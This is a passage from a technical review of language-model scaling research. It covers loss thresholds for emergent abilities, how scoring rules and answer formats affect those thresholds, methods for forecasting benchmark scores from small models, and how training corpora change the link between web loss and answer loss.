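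Du and colleagues looked for the same overlap in two other open model families, LLaMA and Pythia. For four sizes of LLaMA, they read losses and scores off published graphs covering six question-answering and common-sense tasks. Most points lay on a common trend, but during roughly the first tenth of its training the 65-billion-parameter model did worse than smaller ones at the same loss. They suggested that smoothing in the published graphs might explain this, but could not check. Pythia's points fell on common curves on all six tasks they examined. They could not test the threshold with either family, because the largest Pythia model scored at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and no curves for these benchmarks were available for LLaMA.

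In a much smaller experiment that bears on thresholds, *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) trained models of several sizes to recall and continue artificial sequences. Larger models acquired the abilities after fewer training examples, but nearly all sizes did so at about the same held-out loss. The exception was the smallest model, which acquired one of the abilities at a loss about 0.02 higher than the rest.

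### The turn at a loss of 2.2

On eight of the twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the start of training. On the other four (MMLU, C-Eval and two versions of GSM8K), scores stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually. These four tests differ in language, subject and form of answer, so the shared threshold is surprising. Du and colleagues also found a loss threshold on three BIG-Bench tasks that earlier work had listed as emergent.

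They suggested that difficulty separates the two groups. RACE, like MMLU, consists of multiple-choice exam questions with worked examples in the prompt, but RACE also supplies a passage containing the information needed to answer them. MMLU requires knowledge of many subjects, and GSM8K requires several steps of calculation. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't explain why such different tests become possible at the same loss.

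In the OPT results, too, accuracy on six BIG-Bench tasks with sudden improvements rose steeply once perplexity fell below 8, a loss of 2.08 nats per token. (OPT used another corpus and tokenizer, so the closeness to 2.2 means nothing.) Xia and colleagues nevertheless described the learning as smooth, because accuracy grew steadily from one saved copy to the next. Du and colleagues cited the same data as evidence of emergence, because the model's preference for right answers over wrong ones began to grow only late in training. The two descriptions are compatible, because a score can rise gradually after staying flat for so long that nobody could have forecast the rise from weaker models.

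### From a loss threshold to a model size

These results led Du and colleagues to redefine emergence: an ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower pretraining loss have it. This keeps the form of Wei and colleagues' definition but replaces size with loss. In symbols, if the score is rescaled so that guessing counts as zero,

score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

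where L is the pretraining loss, η the threshold, and f a function that rises as L falls. To get from there to a model size, they used a scaling law for a fixed number of training tokens:

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

Here L∞ is the loss that would remain even in an infinitely large model, and N₀ is the size at which the loss is 1 nat above that. The loss reaches the threshold when (N₀/N)^α = η − L∞. Solving for N gives the smallest size at which the ability can appear:

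N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Suppose, with invented constants, that L∞ is 1.7, α is 0.25 and the threshold is 2.2. Then N = N₀ × 0.5^(−4) = 16 N₀. If N₀ is 1 billion parameters, the models behave as follows:

| Parameters | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.70 | Chance |
| 4 billion | 2.41 | Chance |
| 8 billion | 2.29 | Chance |
| 16 billion | 2.20 | At the threshold |
| 32 billion | 2.12 | Above chance |
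| 64 billion | 2.05 | Higher still |

The model size needed for the ability depends on the amount of training text, because more text lowers L∞. A plot of the scores against size would show the ability appearing only above 16 billion parameters, but if more text lowered L∞ to 1.6, a model with 7.7 billion parameters would reach the threshold. The definition therefore allows for cases such as LLaMA-13B, where a smaller model has an ability that a much larger one lacks. It also implies that if L∞ is above the threshold, enlarging the model without adding text will never produce the ability.

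Forecasts of this kind are very sensitive to the threshold. In the example, lowering it from 2.2 to 2.1 would raise the required size from 16 to 39 billion parameters. The formula also doesn't give the threshold, which researchers can identify only after some models have crossed it.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to estimate the loss threshold before a model reaches it. They trained weak models further on examples of the task, which made scores start to rise at a higher loss, and using more examples raised that loss further. They then extrapolated back to a model that sees only the few examples in its prompt. Using saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, they predicted the threshold for four benchmarks to within 0.1 nats. This worked with about a quarter of the computation needed to reach the threshold on MMLU and GSM8K,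 and about half on the other two.

They also applied the method to APPS, a hard programming benchmark on which even the largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, scored close to zero. They predicted that scores would start to rise at a loss about 0.15 nats below that model's. By LLaMA 2's scaling law, a model would need about 325 billion parameters to reach that loss, with a range of 250 to 500 billion.

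### Does the scoring rule create the threshold?

An all-or-nothing scoring rule can make gradual improvement look like flat scores followed by a rise. Du and colleagues therefore rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The threshold appeared with both measures. The Brier score also improved before the threshold, but they argued that this improvement was not real progress on the task.

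Du and colleagues compare two imaginary models that ignore the question. One is always certain that the answer is A, and the other gives each of the four options a probability of 0.25. The correct answer is equally often A, B, C or D, so the first model's Brier score is 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, which averages 1.5. The second model's score is always (1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A model can therefore halve its Brier score just by becoming less confident. Du and colleagues concluded that only scores below 0.75 count as better than guessing, and their models scored below 0.75 only once their loss reached the threshold.

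But a Brier score above 0.75 doesn't prove that a model knows nothing. Add a third imaginary model, which puts 0.7 on its favourite option and 0.1 on each of the others, and whose favourite is right 30% of the time:

| Imaginary model | Accuracy | Average probability of the correct option | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always certain of A | 25% | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| 0.25 on every option | 25% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
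| Overconfident, but knows a little | 30% | 0.28 | 0.96 |

The third model has some knowledge but still gets a worse Brier score than uniform guessing. The probability of the correct option is a better test here. It averages 0.25 for any model that ignores the question, however confident the model is, and rises when the question shifts probability toward the correct option. Since this measure also began to rise at the threshold, the reply holds for MMLU and C-Eval. MMLU's 14,042 questions limit random variation in accuracy to about 0.4 percentage points, so noise around 25% was not concealing much knowledge.

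Other groups got the same result. Snell and colleagues found a turn in the performance curve on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, another multiple-choice test, even when they used a continuous measure based on probabilities.

Du and colleagues also reinterpreted the results for Google's LaMDA, where switching to the Brier score had made jumps disappear. They thought the published scores looked too low and suspected that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided each score by the number of options. If they were right about the division, uniform guessing would score 0.25 on two of the four tasks, 0.1875 on the third and 0.16 on the fourth, and only the largest LaMDA model would have done better than guessing. The smaller models would have started out worse than guessing and improved smoothly towards that level.

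The reply does not cover GSM8K, because Du and colleagues applied continuous measures only to the two exam benchmarks. GSM8K is the main test of reasoning here. Gradual improvement would also be hardest to see there, because it scores long solutions by exact match.

GSM8K scores may have been improving slowly while loss was still above 2.2, even though they looked flat on the graph. If scores above that threshold were just noise, their order should be random. This should weaken the Spearman correlation between loss and score about equally on MMLU and GSM8K, since the three models crossed the threshold at about the same loss on both. But the paper reports a coefficient of −0.804 on MMLU and −0.975 on GSM8K. Greater noise in the MMLU scores after the threshold could explain part of the difference.

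### Practice on the task moves the threshold

A turn that remains after a change of metric may still depend on the test's question format. On MMLU, the prompt lists four options and the model has to answer with a letter. A model that has learned the fact but not how to answer by letter scores at chance. Continuous measures don't fix this, because they use the probabilities of the same letters. The split between runs that Zhao and colleagues found on MMLU came mainly from this format.

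Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tested how much such practice matters. They define training on the test task as including material that resembles a benchmark, such as other multiple-choice questions, but not the benchmark's own questions. They compared 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Models from after November 2023 beat older ones trained with equal computation by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

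They then trained all the models further on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The gap between old and new models shrank to about half a point on both benchmarks, too small to be statistically significant. The older models gained much more from the practice, which suggests that the newer ones had already had plenty of practice.

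Among the older models, MMLU scores began to rise at about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations before practice and at 5.6 × 10²⁰, about a twenty-third as much computation, after 64,000 practice questions. Scores also followed computation much more closely after practice. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of computation explained 63% of the variation in scores before practice and 95% after it.

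HellaSwag provides the clearest evidence that format matters. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues first tested it in the usual way, taking the ending to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, and newer models had no significant advantage. When they listed the endings as lettered options instead, newer models scored 11 points higher than older ones. In this format, HellaSwag scores also stayed flat and then rose, even under the Brier score, although the questions had not changed. MMLU scores rose more smoothly when the test used the probability the model assigned to each answer's text rather than its choice of letter.

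This weakens the view that the MMLU threshold marks the loss at which models acquire the knowledge or reasoning that exam questions need, because part of what they acquire there is the ability to answer by letter. RACE may be a counterexample, since it is also multiple-choice and scores on it improved from the start. This holds only if the models also had to answer RACE questions by letter, rather than choose between the full texts of the answers.

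Answer format cannot explain the threshold on GSM8K in the same way, because the model writes out a solution and a number. Training on 600,000 maths problems also moved that threshold, but it may well have taught the model some mathematics, not just brought out what it already knew. Snell and colleagues leave open which happens in their own experiments.

These results don't refute the finding that equal loss gives equal scores within one training recipe. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues didn't test it, because they plotted scores against computation and their models came from many different corpora. Snell and colleagues tested it with saved copies of OpenLLaMA models of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. At the same pretraining loss, the three sizes scored alike before practice on the task, and practice shifted the loss at which scores started to rise by the same amount in all three. The loss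 thus accounted for the effects of size and training time, but that threshold depended on how much the models had practised the task.

### Where the result applies

The threshold of 2.2 is meaningful only within the experiment that produced it. With a tokenizer that cut the same text into 10% more tokens, it would be 2.0. Du and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing models on a shared public text, with an adjustment for vocabulary. That would make the losses comparable, but the models might still have different thresholds. *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning* (2022) found that perplexity tracked performance well within a single training run but predicted it poorly across models trained on different corpora.

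The threshold may also vary between runs of the same recipe. Du and colleagues could not measure this because they trained only one long run at each size. Among the Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues examined, some of the smaller ones never learned to continue a repeated sequence, while others that differed only in their seed did. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten runs succeeded. A benchmark with thousands of questions averages over many such skills, so its score should vary less, but how much less is unknown for models with billions of parameters.

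Finally, Du and colleagues used only ordinary transformers and one optimiser, AdamW, which LLaMA's developers also used. They say they did not study other optimisers, transformers that send each token through only part of the network, or networks that are not transformers. In their experiment, two models with the same loss could differ only in size and in the amount and schedule of training. Their data cannot rule out that other changes would lower the loss without improving reasoning as much.

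## Forecasting benchmark scores from small models: 46 tasks re-examined

A curve that relates loss to benchmark scores helps a developer plan a large model only if the developer can estimate its shape from small models. Du and colleagues fitted their curves to models that had already reached the scores they described, whereas a forecaster has to fit a curve to small models and extend it. Such extrapolation has worked well for averages over many benchmarks but much less well for single ones.

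### Forecasting an average

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three public corpora: C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. They measured each model's web loss on held-out text from C4, a filtered collection of English web pages, and its error rate on a set of benchmarks, meaning the share of questions it got wrong. For models trained on the same corpus, the average error rate followed the curve

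error rate = ε − k·exp(−γL)

where L is the web loss and ε, k and γ are constants fitted to the data. At very high loss the second term vanishes, so ε is the error rate of a very weak model. If ε and k are both 1 and γ is the number of tokens in the answer, the formula becomes the p^k rule for exact-match scores. Gadre and colleagues point out this connection, but they let the data set all three constants.

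Along this curve, each equal reduction in loss lowers the error rate by more than the one before. With invented constants of ε = 0.85, k = 2 and γ = 0.7, a fall in loss from 3.5 to 3.0 cuts the error rate from 68% to 61%. The next two falls of the same size cut it to 50% and then to 36%.

Gadre and colleagues predicted a large model's loss with a scaling law, then used the curve to convert that loss into an error rate. They fitted the curve to six models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters. They then predicted the average error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that took about 20 times as much computation to train as all six together. For models trained on RedPajama, the forecast missed by 0.05% of the true error rate.

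The 0.05% error was partly luck. The same method was off by 2.94% for the model trained on RefinedWeb, and by 3.6% for a smaller model trained on a very large amount of RedPajama text. When the researchers left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit, the error grew from 0.05% to 10.64%. That model had used nearly nine-tenths of the computation behind the forecast, so forecasting benchmark scores with little computation is harder than the headline result suggests. Predicting loss was easier and needed only about a tenth of the computation.

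Forecasts for single benchmarks were far worse:

| Benchmark | Trained on C4 | Trained on RedPajama | Trained on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 29% | 5% | 26% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 15% | 14% | 17% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 17% | 8% | 2% |
| HellaSwag | 80% | 26% | 82% |
| Average over 17 tasks | 0.14% | 0.05% | 2.94% |

These misses are relative to the true error rate. A miss of 80% could mean predicting that a model will get 54% of the questions wrong when it gets 30% wrong.

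Gadre and colleagues chose the 17 tasks in the average from a set of 46, keeping a task if at least one of their models with 154 million parameters beat chance on it by 10 percentage points. This sensibly avoided measuring noise, but it also removed the tasks hardest for small models, including MMLU. A few of the remaining tasks involve manipulating symbols, but most test reading, common sense or recall, so the accurate forecast of the average is weak evidence about multi-step maths.

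### The other patterns

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the same models and examined all 46 tasks. On only 18 of them, or 39%, did performance improve smoothly enough to lie close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They sorted the other 28 into five patterns:

| Pattern | What happens as loss falls |
|---|---|
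| Inverse | The score gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | The score changes direction, for example falling and then rising |
| Noisy | The score improves, but with a lot of scatter |
| Trendless | The score shows no relation to loss |
| Breakthrough | The score stays flat and then rises steeply |

The 39% figure depends as much on the models tested as on the tasks. A task on which every model scores near chance will show no trend, even if larger models would improve on it steadily. Du and colleagues included larger models in their experiment, and scores on all twelve benchmarks improved as loss fell. But forecasters usually have only small models, so they face the irregular patterns whether or not those would disappear with larger models.

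Even the 17 selected tasks included one, CommonsenseQA, that Lourie and colleagues classed as nonmonotonic. The average score across the 17 was still predictable, partly because independent errors tend to cancel. If each task's forecast missed by about 8 points in a random direction, the forecast for the average would miss by about 8/√17, or 2 points.

Sudden rises on individual tasks can also produce a gradual rise in their average. Suppose that each of ten tasks jumps from 0% to 100%, the first at a loss of 3.0, the next at 2.9, and so on down to 2.1. The average then climbs by 10 points for every 0.1 nats. Someone could extend that line accurately without knowing which task would jump next. Averaging smooths the rise only if the jumps are spread out, so it would do little to smooth scores on tasks like MMLU and GSM8K, which began to rise at the same loss in the experiment by Du and colleagues.

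An average is therefore useful for judging whether a bigger model will be better overall, but a developer who wants to know when a model can solve a particular kind of problem needs a forecast for that kind of problem.

### How the choice of validation text reverses a comparison

When researchers compare models trained on different corpora, their choice of shared validation text can determine which corpus looks better. Lourie and colleagues showed this with CoQA, a test in which a model answers a series of questions about a passage. They plotted CoQA scores for models trained on C4 and on RedPajama against loss on two validation texts: C4 and a collection of code in 100 programming languages. With C4 as the validation text, RedPajama looked better because the models trained on it reached a given score at a higher loss, but with code as the validation text, C4 looked better.

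The models and their CoQA scores were the same in both plots. The likely explanation is that RedPajama includes code, so training on it lowers the loss on code by more than it helps with conversation. Invented numbers show how this works:

| Trained on | CoQA score | Loss on C4 | Loss on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 40% | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| RedPajama | 40% | 2.9 | 1.3 |

Both models score 40%. The RedPajama model has the higher loss on C4, so it seems to have more ability than its loss would suggest. If loss is measured on code instead, the same is true of the C4 model.

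On HellaSwag, the two training corpora gave the same curve of score against loss when the validation text was C4. When the validation text was code, training on C4 gave much higher scores at equal loss. Developers can avoid this dependence on the validation text by comparing scores at equal computation, but they then need models large enough to score above chance.

The experimental setup can also affect how predictably a task's scores change with loss. Using loss on C4 for both sets of models, Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appear in both Gadre and colleagues' study and a 2025 study by Magnusson and colleagues, who trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on several corpora. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in the first study but followed a clean trend in the second. The studies used different architectures and presented the questions differently, and Gadre and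 colleagues offered fewer answer options on CommonsenseQA. It is unclear from this comparison which difference was responsible.

The cause is clearer for BoolQ, a test with yes-or-no questions. Its scores showed no visible trend in the second study because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. A trend appeared across the wider range in the first study. A task can therefore look unpredictable only because the small models tested have similar losses.

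Lourie and colleagues took all their data from these two projects and acknowledge that the projects may share unnoticed biases. They claim that such forecasts are unreliable under current practice. They compare this to the early days of neural networks, which were hard to train until researchers learned how to set them up. For now, they advise researchers to check that a law holds for their own task and set-up before relying on it.

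### Two-step forecasts through the answer loss

OpenAI made an early forecast of this kind for a frontier model. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it predicted GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy shortly after training began, using runs with up to 10,000 times less computation. The formula was L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is computation and c is the floor on loss. The loss was measured on OpenAI's internal code, not on web text.

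OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate and extended it over a factor of 1,000 in computation. Here too, the average was smoother than the results on individual problems, since larger models did worse on some of them.

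Meta used a two-step forecast for Llama 3, a family of models with up to 405 billion parameters. It first related training computation to answer loss on ARC-Challenge, then used an S-shaped curve to convert answer loss into accuracy. The first step uses answer loss because it is less noisy than accuracy.

Meta also used small-model forecasts to help choose Llama 3's training data, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). For each candidate mixture, the developers trained several small models and used them to predict how a large one would perform. They then trained a larger model on the most promising mixture and tested it on important benchmarks. This check is worthwhile because a gain in a small model may not appear in a large one. In a separate experiment in the same paper, adding GSM8K's training problems at the end of pretraining improved the 8-billion-parameter model's GSM8K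 results by 24%, but had a negligible effect on the largest model.

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested the two-step method on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. Their ladder had 16 models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on four amounts of text. They used the ladder to predict the scores of two open OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. Training the ladder took less than 1% of the computation used for the two larger models.

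In the first step, they fitted the answer loss, in bits per byte, with the same kind of formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had used for pretraining loss. For MMLU this gave

answer loss = 0.45 + 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. In the second step, they fitted an S-shaped curve from answer loss to accuracy, using about 1,400 saved copies from the ladder's training runs. The average forecast missed by 3.8 percentage points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger one. On MMLU the misses were only 0.6 and 0.3 points, but on ARC-Challenge they were over 10.

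For the 7-billion-parameter model, Bhagia and colleagues also measured how far each step missed on its own, relative to the true value:

| Benchmark | First step: answer loss | Second step: accuracy from the true answer loss | Both steps together |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Social IQa (social common sense) | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
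| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |

The errors in the two steps added up on ARC-Challenge but partly cancelled on Social IQa, where the complete forecast was more accurate than either step. Benchmarks whose answer loss fluctuated more near the end of a small model's training tended to have larger errors in the second step (a correlation of 0.82). A developer can measure this fluctuation beforehand and use it as a warning that the forecast may be less accurate.

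The researchers also tried forecasting from the web loss on C4 instead of the answer loss. Averaged over the eight benchmarks, the web-loss forecasts missed by about 2.0 points for the smaller target and 3.5 for the larger, smaller errors than those from the answer loss. Most of the advantage came from the two ARC tests. The answer loss did better on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have by far the most questions. Bhagia and colleagues recommend the answer loss as a general rule, because C4 may resemble some benchmarks more than others. Still, within this one recipe, web loss predicted a range of benchmark scores well, though none of the eight tests requires a long calculation.

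In a third version, Bhagia and colleagues replaced the answer loss with a loss computed from all the options because, as Schaeffer and colleagues had pointed out, accuracy depends on the wrong options as well as the right one. The new loss predicted accuracy slightly better in the second step, but the complete forecasts were worse, missing by 9 and 10 points on MMLU. The loss varied so little that small errors in predicting it became large errors in accuracy. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question, accuracy rose from chance to 83% as the loss fell from 0.69 to 0.65.

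In all these results, the model's answer is the option whose text has the lowest loss. When the models had to answer with a letter instead, the small ones scored at chance, so the ladder was useless for forecasting. To forecast letter-format accuracy on MMLU, the researchers had to use copies of the targets saved during the first quarter of the larger one's training and the first half of the smaller one's. For each target, letter-format accuracy rose sharply on every benchmark at the same point in training, which supports the view that a model learns the answer format separately from the knowledge a benchmark tests.

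### Predicting scores directly from computation

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, argue that the detour through loss does more harm than good. If every model gets the same number of training tokens per parameter, they propose that accuracy follows

−ln Q = A/C^α

where Q is accuracy, C is training computation, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests they first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. The formula has only two constants but can describe both a slow start and a later levelling-off. Suppose that a model scores 20% and that α is 0.25:

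| Computation relative to that model | 1/100 | 1/10 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.6% | 6% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 75% |

The 130 experiments used models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens. The training mixture was 75% web text, 15% code and 10% worked maths. The law, fitted to runs that used less computation, predicted the results of runs that used up to 6.7 times more. Its predictions missed by an average of 2.0 percentage points over twelve benchmarks, with the largest miss on GSM8K, at 5.6 points. A variant with separate terms for parameters and tokens, which can handle models trained on more text than usual, missed by an average of 1.8 points in a separate test.

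In a comparison with two-step forecasts, the direct law's average error was 2.0% of the true accuracy, while the two-step forecasts had errors of more than 6%. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this to the second step amplifying errors from the first. However, the direct law's average error over all twelve benchmarks was 4.7%, so the comparison seems to have left out some of the hardest tests, where the law's error was about 10% or more. GSM8K was one of these tests. The direct law's advantage is therefore less certain for multi-step reasoning.

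Errors do compound, as the ARC-Challenge result shows, but this may not be the main cause. The two-step curves also fitted the small models slightly worse on average, so the shape of the curves may be part of the problem. Bhagia and colleagues found that their one-step forecast did worse than their two-step forecast on half of their benchmarks. The one-step formula had seven constants, and they could fit it only to the 16 finished models, because the saved copies were usable only in the second step of the two-step method. Having a simple formula and many data points may matter more than the number of steps.

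The direct law has a narrower use than a law based on loss. It predicts how benchmark scores will change if a developer scales up a particular training recipe, but each new recipe needs its own fit. It also requires models that already do better than chance, and the researchers left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. Models trained only on C4 stayed at chance on code and maths.

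### Forecasts from models that score near zero

A developer may want to forecast a hard benchmark on which all the affordable models fail. For their fine-tuning method, Snell and colleagues describe the score as flat until the loss L falls to a threshold E, and as a straight line after that:

score = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

Here B is the level of the flat part and A the slope of the rise. Fine-tuning on D examples of the task moves the threshold to a higher loss, according to

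E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are fitted constants. The researchers fit all the constants together, then set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to get the threshold for a model without fine-tuning.

The smallest fine-tuning sets, often a few hundred examples, matter most because they are closest to ordinary prompting. Snell and colleagues can forecast at most about four times ahead in computation, which they contrast with the factor of 1,000 in OpenAI's coding forecast. OpenAI started from models that could already solve some of the problems. Snell and colleagues' method is also designed to predict where scores begin to rise, not how high they will go.

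The researchers tried using the method to choose between training corpora. Two versions of the OpenLLaMA models differ only in their data, and the researchers correctly predicted from 3-billion-parameter models that the second version would start to improve on MMLU at a higher loss. They took this as a sign of better data, but they measured the loss on C4. Given the reversal on CoQA, another validation text might have favoured the first version.

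For *Hinted Scaling Laws*, researchers at Stanford left the models as they were and gave them help with the problems in three ways. They showed the model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some of its words hidden, or they let a stronger model influence the choice of each token. They then fitted a single formula to the scores of all models at all levels of help:

score = max(F, a + (b − a)·σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

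C is the logarithm (base 10) of the model's training computation and H is the level of help. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape, a and b are the lower and upper limits of the curve, and F is a floor for models too weak to show progress. Because C and H are added, help can substitute for computation. If β₁ were 1 and β₂ were 4, raising H by 0.5 would have the same effect as training with 100 times as much computation. A weak model with help therefore provides information about a strong model without it, and the forecast comes from setting H to zero.

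The main test used Delphi, an open series of models that differ in training computation by a factor of more than 30,000. The largest scores 25.9% on GSM8K. With help from a stronger model, the researchers predicted this score to within 3 points from models with at most a thousandth of its computation. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models with up to a tenth of the target's computation only reduced the error to 12 points.

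They also tested the first two kinds of help on post-trained models, using problems from the AIME maths competition and expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Across all model families and benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for ordinary curves. Some ordinary forecasts were far off because scores near zero barely constrain the curve; one predicted nearly 100% on AIME for a model that scored 12%.

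Forecasts for Delphi missed by an average of 3.3 points when the researchers trained several copies of each small model with different random seeds and averaged over them, but by 10.2 points when they used a single copy for most levels of computation. The method also needs worked solutions or a suitable stronger model. Delphi was the only one of the five families built as a ladder with one data recipe, so most of the evidence comes from models that may differ in more than size.

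Held (2026), who introduced Delphi, had forecast the largest model's accuracy differently. The smaller Delphi models scored at chance, so Held took the relation between loss and accuracy from models outside the series. This works only if a given loss corresponds to the same ability in those models as in Delphi, even though their training data may differ.

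## How training data changes what a given loss means

Two models with the same web loss can have very different answer losses if they were trained on different text, so a curve borrowed from models trained on other data, like the one Held used for Delphi, can mislead. Models trained on the same text mostly have similar answer losses at a given web loss, even when they differ in size or have quite different architectures. The evidence for both points comes largely from experiments that relate a model's loss on one kind of text to its loss on another.

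### The loss-to-loss law

At Harvard, Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, 88 on each of six corpora. The corpora included general web pages (FineWeb), educational web pages (FineWeb-Edu), mathematical and scientific text (ProofPile 2) and pure code (StarCoder). For models trained on the same corpus, answer loss followed

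answer loss = K · (loss − E)^κ + E′

The loss on the right was the pretraining loss, but later work found that the formula also fits when web loss replaces it. K and κ are fitted constants. E is the loss that a model of unlimited size trained on unlimited text from the corpus would still have, and E′ is that model's answer loss.

E′ depends on both the training corpus and the benchmark. Suppose that in some corpus, "The capital of Australia is" is followed by "Canberra" 60% of the time and "Sydney" 40%. A perfect predictor of that corpus gives Canberra a probability of 0.6, so its answer loss is 0.51 nats, and making the model larger won't lower that loss. A corpus with fewer such mistakes would have a lower E′.

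The constants also differ between benchmarks. For models trained on FineWeb-Edu, the published fits give these answer losses:

| Pretraining loss | HellaSwag | MMLU, science and maths subjects | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3.08 | 3.80 | 4.80 |
| 2.6 | 2.68 | 3.25 | 4.03 |
| 2.2 | 2.31 | 2.49 | 2.83 |

HellaSwag's answer loss falls almost linearly with the pretraining loss (κ = 1.08). On ARC-Easy, where κ is 0.36, the first reduction of 0.4 nats in pretraining loss lowers the answer loss by 0.77 and the second lowers it by 1.20. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that school science questions resemble rare text in the corpus, which models learn only when they are larger or trained for longer. They saw the opposite when they used StarCoder to test models trained on web text with little code, as each further improvement on web text helped less with code.

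Comparing pretraining losses from different corpora can be misleading. The fitted loss floor E was 0.85 nats per token for StarCoder and 2.17 for FineWeb, but the ideal model trained on StarCoder would have a higher answer loss on HellaSwag (2.48) than the one trained on FineWeb (2.08).

The researchers tested the law on 3.3-billion-parameter models trained with 20 times the computation of any model used to fit it. It usually extrapolated well, although its predictions were noisier for benchmark answers than for ordinary text. They suspect that its failures come from poor estimates of the floors, which is plausible because such estimates varied widely between samples in Lourie and colleagues' experiments.

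Brandfonbrener and colleagues also plotted benchmark error rates against pretraining loss, and each training corpus had its own curve. When they used answer loss instead, models from all six corpora fell roughly on one curve, except perhaps at high losses. This suggests that the training data mainly affect how web loss translates into answer loss, and have much less effect on how answer loss translates into accuracy.

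### How the model with the lower loss can give worse answers

An invented example with K and κ both equal to 1 shows what different floors can do. The law then reduces to

answer loss = web loss − E + E′

Corpus A has a web-loss floor of 2.0 and an answer-loss floor of 1.2, so answer loss is web loss minus 0.8. Corpus B has floors of 1.8 and 1.6, so answer loss is web loss minus 0.2.

| Web loss | Answer loss after training on A | Answer loss after training on B |
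|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 2.0 | 1.2 (floor) | 1.8 |
| 1.8 | Out of reach | 1.6 (floor) |

A model trained on A with a web loss of 2.5 has an answer loss of 1.7, while a model trained on B with a web loss of 2.4 has an answer loss of 2.2. The second model is better at predicting web text but worse at predicting the answer. If the answer is a single token, the first model typically gives it a probability of 0.18 and the second 0.11.

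To match the first model, a developer using corpus B would have to reduce web loss to 1.9, only 0.1 above the floor. Scaling up can't make up for the difference between the corpora, because no model trained on B can get an answer loss below 1.6, which a model trained on A reaches at a web loss of 2.4.

If two models are both trained on A, or both on B, however, the one with the lower web loss always has the lower answer loss. A developer can therefore rank designs trained on one corpus by web loss, as long as the designs don't change K, κ or the floors.

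### Which changes move the curve

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 6,000 saved copies of models to find out which changes to the training setup leave the curve unchanged. They trained a base model and plotted its answer loss against its loss on general text. Then they changed one part of the setup, trained again from scratch, and checked whether the new points fell on the old curve. Each curve typically used 200 to 800 saved copies from several model sizes and random seeds.

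The researchers trained Llama models, which are transformers, and Mamba models, which are state-space models. A state-space model carries forward a running summary of the text so far instead of looking back at earlier tokens. The training corpora were FineWeb-Edu, C4 and a version of The Pile without copyrighted text. The Pile is a public mixture of sources such as web pages, books, papers and code. The researchers also included public models with up to 20 billion parameters.

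They measured how far each change moved the curve by the area between the old and new curves, with both losses in bits per byte, from 0 to 2:

| What changed | Area between the curves |
|---|---|
| Training corpus | 0.22 |
| Architecture (Llama or Mamba) | 0.02 |
| Model size | 0.02 |
| Context length (how much text the model can use at once) | 0.02 |
| Optimiser settings | 0.02 |
| Tokenizer | 0.01 |

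Changing the training corpus moved the curve at least ten times as far as changing anything else. Even removing duplicate documents from The Pile shifted it slightly. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that developers should choose their data to suit the final use and can then pick the architecture that trains most efficiently.

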